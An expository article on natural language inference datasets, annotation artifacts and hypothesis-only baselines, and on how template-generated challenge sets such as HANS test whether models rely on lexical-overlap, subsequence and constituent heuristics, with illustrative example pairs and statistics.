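# Template-generated challenge sets and the HANS test of syntactic heuristics in natural language inference

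## Natural language inference and the need for targeted tests

A challenge set tests a language system on chosen phenomena, however rare they are in ordinary text. For some challenge sets, a researcher writes a template, which is a sentence pattern with open slots, and a program fills the slots from word lists. The pattern determines the correct answer for every item. The best-known set of this kind in natural language inference is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to find out whether models that scored well on the field's ordinary tests use the meaning of a sentence or merely match its words.

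### The task and its labels

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In older work, it is called recognising textual entailment. Most large datasets use three labels. The examples here come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

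| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (the hypothesis is true if the premise is) | A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. |
| Neutral (it may be true or false) | An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. |
| Contradiction (it is false if the premise is true) | A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. |

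A label applies to a premise and hypothesis together, so the same hypothesis can have different labels with different premises. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example "Two children are swimming in the pool". This hypothesis follows from a premise about two boys swimming in the pool, is neutral with respect to one about two girls playing basketball, and contradicts one about two women swimming in the pool.

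By a strict logical standard, that last label is wrong, because a pool can hold two women and two children at once. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same two swimmers. Under this standard, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true, and it contradicts the hypothesis only if no possible situation makes both true. Under the looser standard, the label depends on what a person would normally conclude from the premise, using common knowledge and assuming that both sentences are about the same thing.

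Bowman and colleagues explain why labellers of a large dataset should neither always nor never assume that two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they report one event, but are compatible if they report two. If labellers never assume a single event, few sentences other than sweeping universal claims can contradict anything, but if they always assume one, a sentence about somebody's lunch contradicts a sentence about an appointment to the US Supreme Court. Bowman and colleagues avoided both problems in SNLI by tying both sentences to one photograph, so that "definitely false" meant false of that photograph.

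The workers who labelled SNLI therefore applied the looser standard, under instructions to draw on "what you know about the world". They agreed fairly well. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each added a label. At least three of the five labels matched in 98% of these pairs, but all five matched in only 58%. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

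### How SNLI and MNLI came about

Before 2015, the main source of hand-labelled NLI pairs was the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, which offered fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues built a much larger dataset by having crowd workers write the sentences. About 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read captions from a photo collection without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs.

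Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same method with a wider range of text. Their Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI or MultiNLI) has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The hypotheses were written by 387 workers. Most of the models later tested with HANS were trained on MNLI.

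Asking every worker for one hypothesis per label makes the three classes equal in size, so a system that always gives the same answer is right only about a third of the time. But people who have to invent many sentences to order develop habits. They make a caption false by adding "not" or "nobody", make a sentence that might be true by adding a reason or a purpose, and make one that must be true by replacing "dog" with "animal" or just deleting some words.

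Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found all of these habits in the data. Negation words were strongly associated with contradiction, modifiers and "because" with neutral, and generic nouns with entailment. Length also varied with the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. SNLI's instructions probably caused some of these patterns. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", they offered "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses.

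### Labels without premises

In 2018 three groups independently tested such datasets by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises, and measuring how often it predicted the correct label. If predicting the label requires both sentences, the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most frequent label. Gururangan and colleagues used an off-the-shelf text classifier based on words and word pairs. Tsuchiya used naive Bayes, a simpler method that counts single words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network and ran it on ten datasets.

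| Study | Dataset | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Tsuchiya | SNLI | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | MNLI, genres seen in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | MNLI, new genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| Tsuchiya | SICK | 56.7% | 56.7% |

SICK is an exception. It also describes everyday scenes, but its builders used hand-written rules to derive its sentences from existing ones, and the hypotheses alone did not reveal the labels. Generating sentences by rule does not always prevent such clues, however. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined used general templates to turn older annotations into NLI pairs, and the hypothesis-only model reached 86.6% on it, above the best reported result for a model given both sentences.

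The success of a premise-blind classifier does not prove that full NLI models also rely on cues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs of this by splitting each test set into items that their premise-blind classifier got right (easy) and items that it got wrong (hard). The best of three strong models fell from 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI to 72.7% on the hard part, and from 87.6% to 64.1% on MNLI. The hard scores are still about twice what guessing would give, so the models were clearly using the premise to some extent. Tsuchiya tested the models' reliance on the hypothesis more directly by replacing every word of the premise with an "unknown word" symbol. One of his two networks still labelled 54.1% of SNLI correctly, with 66.0% on the easy items and 33.7%, about chance, on the hard ones.

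Hypotheses written by language models, like those written by crowd workers, can give away the label without the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on such data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction in SNLI.

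### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

Dataset builders usually hold back part of their collection as the test. Such a test is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as the training data, and it has a blind spot that a little arithmetic makes clear. Take some shortcut, and let *q* be the share of pairs on which it gives the wrong label. Any model's accuracy is then

accuracy = (1 − *q*) × (accuracy where the shortcut is right) + *q* × (accuracy where the shortcut is wrong).

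If a shortcut gives the wrong answer on a fraction *q* of the test examples, a model that always follows it scores 1 − *q*, at most *q* below a model that has fully mastered the task. A model is likely to learn a shortcut precisely when the shortcut rarely fails in the training data, which makes *q* small in the test data too.

For some shortcuts, *q* is tiny. McCoy and colleagues found that only 261 of the 392,702 pairs in MNLI's training set go against the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. If the test data have the same proportion, a model that got every such pair wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

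MNLI has a second test set with genres that are absent from training, but its pairs reflect the same habits because Williams and colleagues collected them from the same workers with much the same prompts. The premise-blind classifier scored less than two points lower on the new genres, and the strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained scored 0.2 points lower.

The hypothesis-only check is also insufficient, because it can detect only shortcuts that work from the hypothesis alone. Word overlap depends on both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues noted that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. A model that exploits this difference uses the premise, so a classifier trained only on hypotheses cannot reveal the shortcut. Detecting it requires many test items on which the shortcut fails,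 and these must be constructed deliberately.

### Test suites in the 1990s and their return

People were making such items long before neural networks became dominant. *TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, describes a European project that ran from 1993 to 1996 and produced about 5,000 test items each for English, French and German. The paper contrasts the test suite (the older name for a challenge set) with the test corpus, a sample of real text. A corpus shows language as it occurs, while a test suite gives the researcher control. It isolates one phenomenon, holds everything else constant, covers the possibilities systematically, and includes ungrammatical examples, which a corpus seldom supplies.

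The test items used a small vocabulary, short declarative sentences and as few modifiers as possible. The project made ungrammatical items from grammatical ones by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words, so "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". A grammar-based program generated some of the items. When the aerospace company Aerospatiale ran a commercial French grammar checker on the suite, it found that the product handled agreement well but could not handle complementation (the objects and clauses that a verb or adjective takes), a difference that an average score on real text would have hidden.

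The equivalent for inference was FraCaS, named after a project on computational semantics. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) presented it in *Using the Framework* as a way to evaluate the inferential competence of both language systems and semantic theories. It has 346 hand-written problems, each with one or more premises, and nearly all include a question to answer with yes, no or don't know. MacCartney later turned the questions into hypotheses in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*.

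FraCaS applies the strict standard. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails "Some delegates finished the survey", but "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail "No delegate finished the report", since somebody may have finished it late. The second hypothesis is a contiguous sequence of words from its premise, so FraCaS already contained, in 1996, an item of the kind that models would later get wrong in HANS. But it had very few such items, and a few hundred problems spread over nine topics cannot show whether a model fails on a construction systematically or only on one wording.

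Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe a hiatus of a couple of decades in the use of test suites, and speculate that large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced them. By 2018 test suites were in use again, most often for NLI and machine translation. Most of the new sets covered a few properties rather than a whole grammar, often with thousands of items for each property.

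Two of them led directly to HANS. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, used templates to make comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". Pairing this sentence with itself gives an entailment, while pairing it with "The man is more cheerful than the woman" gives a contradiction, although the words are identical. The set has 14,670 pairs for this pattern, half of them contradictions, and another 14,670 for each of two variants with "less" and "not". A model that ignores word order cannot score above 50%, and InferSent, a leading sentence-encoding network of the time, scored barely higher than that.

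Dasgupta and colleagues then looked in SNLI for the source of the failure. Only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the highest word overlap were contradictions, compared with a third of the whole corpus. They called the resulting rule of thumb, that high overlap means entailment, "ecologically valid", meaning that it works in the environment where the model learned it.

McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, moved from loose overlap to a precise hypothesis about syntax, that models may treat a sentence as entailing all of its subsequences. This is usually safe, as with "John likes Baltimore a lot", which entails "John likes Baltimore". But it is sometimes badly wrong, as with "Alice believes Mary is lying", which does not entail "Alice believes Mary". They conjectured that untrained workers asked for a false sentence would almost never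 write one like this, so neither the training data nor the standard score would reflect such cases.

Their pilot used a single template, which consisted of a subject, one of four verbs ("heard", "believed", "felt" or "claimed") and a clause. All the material came from MNLI, so that no word or word combination would be new to the models. One item has the premise "The Knights believed the story was awful" and the hypothesis "The Knights believed the story". They generated 200 pairs and kept the 88 that at least two of three crowd workers found sensible and labelled as not entailed.

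Five neural models that scored between 61% and 75% on MNLI scored between 3% and 24% on these pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. Most of their few correct answers came from premises that happened to contain a negation word, as in "They heard the tapes are of no importance". When McCoy and Linzen deleted the negations, no model scored above 3%, so the models had apparently been using negation as another shortcut.

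The pilot had only one construction and 88 items, so it could show that the failure existed but not how widespread it was. McCoy and Linzen planned a broader suite with more constructions, covering heuristics based on word overlap as well as subsequences. They published it with Ellie Pavlick the following year as HANS.

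## How a template produces items with known labels

A template for natural language inference consists of a premise pattern and a hypothesis pattern with shared slots. Each slot has a type, such as noun or verb, and each type has a word list. Constraints limit which words can be combined. The template has a single label, which its writer claims is correct for every permitted filling.

McCoy and colleagues illustrate their method with a template whose premise is "The N1 P the N2 V" and whose hypothesis is "The N2 V". For example, filling in the template can give the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran".

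| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise pattern | The N1 P the N2 V |
| Hypothesis pattern | The N2 V |
| Nouns, for N1 and N2 | lawyer, actor, judge, doctor, banker, senator, artist, manager, tourist, athlete |
| Prepositions, for P | near, behind, by, next to |
| Verbs, for V | slept, danced, ran, shouted, resigned, waited |
| Constraint | N1 and N2 are different nouns |
| Label | Non-entailment |

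There are ten choices for N1, nine remaining choices for N2, four for P and six for V, so the template yields 10 × 9 × 4 × 6 = 2,160 pairs, all labeled non-entailment. The hypothesis depends only on N2 and V, so the pairs contain only 60 different hypotheses, each of which occurs with 36 premises.

### Generating the items

A program can turn the template into test items in six steps:

1. It draws a random word for each slot, for example "lawyer", "near", "actor" and "ran".
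2. It checks the constraints. If it has drawn "lawyer" for both N1 and N2, it discards the draw and starts again.
3. It puts each word into the form that the sentence requires, so that subjects and verbs agree.
4. It writes out the premise and copies the words for N2 and V into the hypothesis.
5. It compares the new pair with the earlier ones and discards it if it is a duplicate.
6. It attaches the template's label, and repeats the process until the template has its quota of items.

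The third step is trivial in the English past tense, because "ran" is correct after both "the lawyer" and "the lawyers". In the present tense, the verb would have to agree with N1 in the premise and with N2 in the hypothesis, as in "The lawyer near the actors runs" and "The actors run". The hypothesis would then contain a word form missing from the premise, which would spoil a test of word overlap. HANS avoids this problem by using the past tense. Passive sentences still need "was" or "were", so HANS has separate patterns for singular and plural nouns.

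The HANS program stores each hypothesis as a list of word positions in the premise. For "The lawyer near the actor ran", the list points to the fourth, fifth and sixth words, "the actor ran". This guarantees that the hypothesis contains no new words, whichever words the program picks to fill the template.

TextFlint, a software library that includes a re-implementation of the HANS generator, has a stricter rule against repetition. It rejects a premise if any word other than "the" occurs twice, and it counts "actor" and "actors" as the same word. It takes the label from the template before filling any slot, so the finished sentences cannot affect the label.

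Quotas are necessary because some templates can produce many more pairs than others. Suppose a test also includes the template "The N1 and the N2 V", again with the hypothesis "The N2 V", but with the label entailment. With the same word lists, this template yields only 10 × 9 × 6 = 540 pairs. If the program generated every possible pair from both templates, non-entailment would be four times as common as entailment. HANS instead has 1,000 items for each of its thirty subcases, and half of the subcases have the label entailment. Some subcases have several versions of their pattern, and the program chooses among these with fixed probabilities.

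The sampling method also affects how often each kind of sentence appears. The HANS version of the worked template allows verbs with objects, as in "The lawyer near the actor thanked the judge". The program has 32 noun forms (16 nouns in the singular and plural), 5 prepositions, 8 verbs without objects and 16 verbs with them. If no noun may occur twice, these lists permit about 2.2 million pairs. Fewer than 2% of those have a verb without an object, so sampling evenly from all the pairs would produce hardly any sentences like "The lawyer near the actor ran". But the HANS program chooses the verb first, with an equal chance for each of the 24 verbs, so about a third of the items have a verb without an object.

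### Proving the label

To prove non-entailment under the strict standard, it is enough to describe one possible situation where the premise is true and the hypothesis is false.

Take "The lawyer near the actor ran". Its structure is

[The lawyer [near the actor]] ran.

The subject of "ran" is the whole phrase "the lawyer near the actor", which refers to the lawyer. The words "near the actor" only help to identify which lawyer ran. Although the words "the actor ran" appear consecutively in the premise, "the actor" is not the subject of "ran".

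If one lawyer and one actor are standing close together and only the lawyer runs, then "The lawyer near the actor ran" is true and "The actor ran" is false, so the first sentence does not entail the second.

The same argument works for the other fillings. Let *a* be the only N1 and *b*, a different person, the only N2. Let *a* stand in the relation P to *b*, and let V be true of *a* but false of *b*. The premise is then true, because it attributes V to *a*, and the hypothesis is false, because it attributes V to *b*. This situation is possible for all 2,160 pairs, because two people can be near, behind, by or next to each other while only one of them sleeps, dances, runs, shouts, resigns or waits.

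This proof depends on the word lists as well as the pattern. "Together with" behaves much like a preposition, so someone compiling the list might well include it alongside "next to". But "The lawyer together with the actor resigned" entails "The actor resigned". If "together with" replaced "next to" in the list, 540 of the 2,160 labels would be wrong, even though every sentence would still fit the pattern.

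An unsuitable verb can cause the same problem. "The lawyer near the actor existed" entails "The actor existed", because nobody can be near an actor who does not exist. The label also depends on the rule that N1 and N2 must differ. Without it, the program could generate "The lawyer near the lawyer ran" with the hypothesis "The lawyer ran", and a reader could reasonably decide that the hypothesis follows.

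Proving an entailment label is harder in one respect, since the hypothesis has to be true in every situation that makes the premise true. "The lawyer and the actor ran" entails "The actor ran" because it means that each of them ran. But the label would be wrong for a verb that describes something people do jointly. "The lawyer and the actor met" means that they met each other, so it does not entail "The actor met", which is barely a complete sentence.

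### Fixed templates, grammars and edited sentences

The example template has a fixed number of slots, so its author can list all its sentences. A recursive grammar has rules that can apply to their own output. For example, a rule might define a noun phrase as "the" and a noun, optionally followed by a preposition and another noun phrase. This rule produces "the lawyer near the actor", "the lawyer near the actor behind the judge", and longer phrases without limit. Even with the small word lists, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 69,120 premises with exactly two prepositions and three different nouns.

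A grammar produces more varied sentence structures, but its author has to show that the label stays correct after every application of the rules. That is easy here, because the verb still describes the first noun, however many phrases follow that noun. It is much harder if the rules can also add negations, conditionals or verbs like "believed", each of which can change what the sentence entails.

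Many generators lie between a fixed template and a recursive grammar. In HANS, the program can expand a verb slot into a verb and its object, or fill another slot with a short relative clause such as "who danced", but these expansions cannot contain further expansions. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses more flexible templates. They specify the order of the phrases, but some let the program choose any verb and then build whatever that verb requires, which may be an object or a whole clause.

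A different approach is to edit existing sentences. Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021) call this a transformation in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*. Its advantage is that each edited item can be compared with its original, so a difference in a model's performance between the two measures the effect of the edit.

The disadvantage is that the editor has less control over the rest of the sentence. Replacing "dog" with "animal" in a premise or hypothesis can have different effects depending on whether the sentence contains "every" or "not". Belinkov and Glass describe two projects that replaced words in SNLI pairs with related words, such as synonyms and antonyms, and then had people verify the results. Warstadt and colleagues also note that some edits suit only one phenomenon. For example, researchers can test agreement by changing the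 verb in Wikipedia sentences from singular to plural, but this does not work for most other parts of grammar.

### Tests with other kinds of answer

A template can fix any answer that follows from its pattern, and not just an entailment label. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, tests whether a language model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Its templates produce two sentences that differ in one respect, such as:

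- These casseroles disgust Kayla.
- These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

The first sentence is the right answer because its verb agrees with a plural subject. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so the test is whether the model gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second. The model needs no training on the task.

Probability also depends on a sentence's length and how common its words are, so the two sentences in a BLiMP pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. A few pairs differ in length because the program counts an expression like "drop by" as one item. The shared wording also makes odd content less harmful. The generator sometimes produces sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are then equally implausible, and Warstadt and colleagues argue that any difference in probability still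 reflects the grammatical contrast.

BLiMP has 67 types of sentence pair, with 1,000 pairs of each type. To generate them, Warstadt and colleagues labelled more than 3,000 vocabulary items with the grammatical and semantic features that determine which words can combine. The two sentences in a pair must be the same length, which restricts what the set can cover. Ellipsis, for example, normally makes a sentence shorter, so BLiMP includes only a few special cases of it. Even with the large vocabulary, the sentences often vary little in structure, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023).

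In CheckList, a testing method by Ribeiro and colleagues, the expected answer can be a relation between two predictions. Mille and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier, which labels a text as positive or negative. Adding a negation should reverse the classifier's prediction, while changing a name should not affect it. A template such as "NAME enjoyed the film" can test both. Replacing "Maria" with "Elena" should leave the prediction the same, but changing the sentence to "Maria did not enjoy the film" should turn a positive prediction into a negative one.

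Neither test needs a label for the original sentence, so a researcher can apply the same changes to unannotated text. But a classifier that calls every text positive passes all the name tests, so only the negation tests reveal the problem. Word choice matters here, as it does in HANS. "The film was not excellent" may still describe a good film, so adding "not" to a sentence with "excellent" does not guarantee a negative review.

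These methods work only if the change to the input determines what should happen to the output. Mille and colleagues point out that it does not when a model writes a text, such as a summary. Many different summaries are correct, so a changed summary may be just as good as the original.

### What templates offer that annotation does not

Once a template exists, generating items from it takes little effort. Belinkov and Glass report that challenge sets written by hand typically have hundreds of items, while those built automatically range from several thousand to more than a million. The main effort is the expert work on patterns, word lists and constraints, which does not increase with the number of items generated.

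People can still check a sample. For BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues asked twenty people to choose the better sentence in five pairs of each type, and paid 25 cents for every five judgements. At this rate, the 6,700 judgements would cost about $335, while twenty judgements on every pair in BLiMP would cost $67,000. The majority choice matched the intended answer in 96.4% of the sampled pairs. They left out two further types that failed the check. A mistake in a template can affect a thousand items, while an annotator's mistake usually affects one, so it is important to check every type.

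Whoever writes the templates also decides how common each label is. In HANS, every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, and it follows from the premise in 15,000 pairs but not in the other 15,000. MNLI's training set has only 261 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

Pairing templates carefully can also remove clues that would let a classifier predict the label from the hypothesis alone. "The N1 P the N2 V" and "The N1 and the N2 V" produce the same 60 hypotheses with opposite labels. If a test contains each hypothesis equally often under both templates, a classifier given only the hypothesis is right half the time. The premises still differ obviously, because only one template contains "and", so it helps that HANS includes prepositional phrases and conjunctions in both its entailed and its non-entailed subcases.

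Errors are also easier to trace than in annotated data. A pair from MNLI may combine a negation, a rare word and a long relative clause, so a wrong answer has many possible explanations. Each HANS item comes with a record of its subcase and template, and the scoring program reports accuracy for each subcase and template. Suppose a model predicts that both "The lawyer near the actor ran" and "The lawyer and the actor ran" entail "The actor ran". If it does the same for hundreds of combinations of nouns and verbs, unfamiliar vocabulary is an unlikely cause. The model is failing to distinguish a phrase that modifies the subject from one that adds a second subject.

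Finally, the program can produce new items on demand. McCoy and colleagues used the same thirty subcases to generate another 30,000 pairs, none of them in the test set, and used these as extra training data. A model can't succeed on new items by memorising the answers to particular pairs, but it can still learn to recognise the templates, because the new sentences follow the same patterns as the old ones.

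## The three heuristics and the HANS items that expose them

McCoy and colleagues built HANS around three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that a model could use without working out what the sentences mean. Each gives the answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis stands in a certain formal relation to the premise:

- Lexical overlap heuristic: a premise entails every hypothesis made only of its words, in any order.
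- Subsequence heuristic: a premise entails every unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent heuristic: a premise entails every complete phrase or clause in its parse tree.

A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases, divides those into smaller phrases, and so on down to single words. Each of these units is a constituent. With brackets in place of a drawn tree, the sentence "The judges heard the actors resigned" looks like this:

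[The judges] [heard [[the actors] [resigned]]]

In the premise "The judges heard the actors resigned", "the actors resigned" is a constituent because one pair of brackets in the parse encloses exactly those words. "The judges heard the actors" is not a constituent because it includes only part of the inner clause, omitting "resigned". It is still an unbroken run of words from the premise, so the subsequence heuristic labels it as entailed and the constituent heuristic does not apply. The correct label is non-entailment, since the judges may have heard about the resignation from somebody else.

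The three relations are nested. Every constituent is a subsequence because its words are adjacent, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap because it contains only words from the premise. The reverse is not always true in either case, as these pairs show. The last pair comes from SNLI and the others from McCoy and colleagues.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Correct label |
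|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | Yes | No | No | Non-entailment |
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes | No | No | Entailment |
| The judges heard the actors resigned. | The judges heard the actors. | Yes | Yes | No | Non-entailment |
| Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | Yes | Yes | No | Entailment |
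| If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Non-entailment |
| The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. | The judges shouted. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entailment |
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | No | No | No | Entailment |

A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic labels the first six pairs as entailment and gets three of them wrong. A model that follows only the constituent heuristic must get the "If" pair wrong, but could get all the others right. None of the heuristics applies to the soccer pair, so a model that uses them needs another way to handle such pairs, which make up nearly all of MNLI.

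*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a paper on a very large language model, describes the lexical overlap heuristic more loosely, as covering sentences that share many words. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis must also appear in the premise, and this difference matters. In *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022), Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar measured overlap as the proportion of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They trained BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of text, on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs with different amounts of overlap.

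| Overlap | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to just under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

The strong preference for entailment appeared only at full overlap. A single new word in the hypothesis apparently removed most of it, and at low overlap the model favored non-entailment. HANS tests only pairs with full overlap, so a model's score on it does not measure how the model treats pairs with less overlap.

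### Why models might learn the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues expected models trained on MNLI to adopt these heuristics partly because of the training data. They searched the MNLI training set for pairs that met each heuristic's condition and counted how often the label was entailment.

| Condition | Supporting pairs (entailed) | Contradicting pairs (not entailed) | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
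| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

Only about a third of all MNLI pairs have the label entailment, so any of the three conditions is a strong clue.

Because the conditions are nested, each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Subtracting the constituent row from the subsequence row leaves 270 supporting and 14 contradicting pairs in which the hypothesis is a subsequence but not a constituent. MNLI's 392,702 training examples therefore include 14 in which the heuristic fails as it does for "The judges heard the actors". In one such pair, the premise is that "top Enron executives were free to exercise their stock options" and the hypothesis is "Top Enron executives were free to exercise". Subtracting the subsequence row from the lexical overlap row leaves 884 supporting and 189 contradicting pairs. The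 heuristic is right on only 82% of those, so the evidence for it is weakest where the hypothesis rearranges the premise or leaves out words from the middle.

Even the 261 contradicting pairs may do little to discourage the lexical overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "This is not a contradiction" with the hypothesis "This is a contradiction". A model could get these right by learning that full overlap means entailment, and that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction. The second rule is another shortcut that doesn't depend on sentence structure. McCoy and Linzen had already found signs of such a rule in their pilot, where the models' few correct answers mostly disappeared once the premises contained no negation.

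Negation does not explain the other 128 pairs, which are about one in 3,000 of the pairs in the training set. For example, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". If none of the supporting pairs contains a negation of this kind, the lexical overlap heuristic is right on 2,158 of the remaining 2,286 pairs, or 94%.

Only 2,419 pairs, or 0.6% of the training set, meet the lexical overlap condition, and 2,158 of those support the heuristic. MNLI therefore contains few counterexamples that would train a model not to use the heuristic, but 2,158 supporting examples may not be enough to teach it.

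Because the imbalance appeared in a dataset with many genres, McCoy and colleagues suspected that it came from how crowd workers write hypotheses. They expected any dataset collected this way to have the same problem. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest that workers reuse the premise's words because this takes less effort than finding new ones and is an easy way to write a sentence that must be true.

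But changing the workers' task does not necessarily help. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared the usual method with two alternatives in which workers labelled ready-made pairs instead of writing hypotheses. Word overlap predicted the label much more strongly in the data from both alternatives. The comparison used a graded measure of overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two sentences), so it doesn't show how many pairs met the strict HANS condition. It does suggest that the association doesn't come only from the habits of people who write hypotheses, since sentences that share many words often mean similar things.

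The other reason concerned how models represent sentences. A model that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words cannot distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors", so the lexical overlap heuristic suits it. A recurrent network reads words in order and may come to rely on runs of adjacent words, as the subsequence heuristic does. A model that combines phrases according to a parse tree computes a separate representation for each constituent, so it can easily check whether the hypothesis matches one. McCoy and colleagues tested a model of each type for this reason, along with BERT.

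### The thirty subcases

For each heuristic, HANS has five subcases where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each subcase has 1,000 items, which makes 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in total. McCoy and colleagues also divided the subcases into 114 finer categories by template version and key word, so "believed" and "assumed", for example, belong to different categories.

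The lexical overlap subcases mostly test who did what to whom.

| Label | Subcase | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Untangling relative clauses | The athlete who the judges admired called the manager. | The judges admired the athlete. |
| Entailment | Prepositional phrases | The tourists by the actor called the authors. | The tourists called the authors. |
| Entailment | Relative clauses | The actors that danced saw the author. | The actors saw the author. |
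| Entailment | Conjunctions | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. | The secretaries saw the actors. |
| Entailment | Passives | The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. |
| Non-entailment | Subject and object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. |
| Non-entailment | Prepositional phrases | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. |
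| Non-entailment | Relative clauses | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. |
| Non-entailment | Conjunctions | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. |
| Non-entailment | Passives | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. |

The passive is one of four constructions that occur under both labels. A passive premise entails the active sentence with the two nouns swapped, but not the active sentence with the nouns in their original order. A model that predicted entailment when the nouns kept their order, and non-entailment otherwise, would therefore get both passive subcases wrong.

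Three of the subsequence subcases have names from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and use sentences that readers tend to misread at first.

| Label | Subcase | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Conjunctions | The actor and the professor shouted. | The professor shouted. |
| Entailment | Adjectives | Happy professors mentioned the lawyer. | Professors mentioned the lawyer. |
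| Entailment | Understood argument | The author read the book. | The author read. |
| Entailment | Relative clause on object | The artists avoided the actors that performed. | The artists avoided the actors. |
| Entailment | Prepositional phrase on object | The authors called the judges near the doctor. | The authors called the judges. |
| Non-entailment | NP/S | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. |
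| Non-entailment | Prepositional phrase on subject | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. |
| Non-entailment | Relative clause on subject | The secretary that admired the senator called the artist. | The senator called the artist. |
| Non-entailment | MV/RR | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. |
| Non-entailment | NP/Z | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. |

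In the NP/S subcase, either a noun phrase (NP) or a whole sentence (S) can follow the verb. In "heard the secretary resigned", "the secretary" looks like the object of "heard" until "resigned" shows that it is the subject of a new clause.

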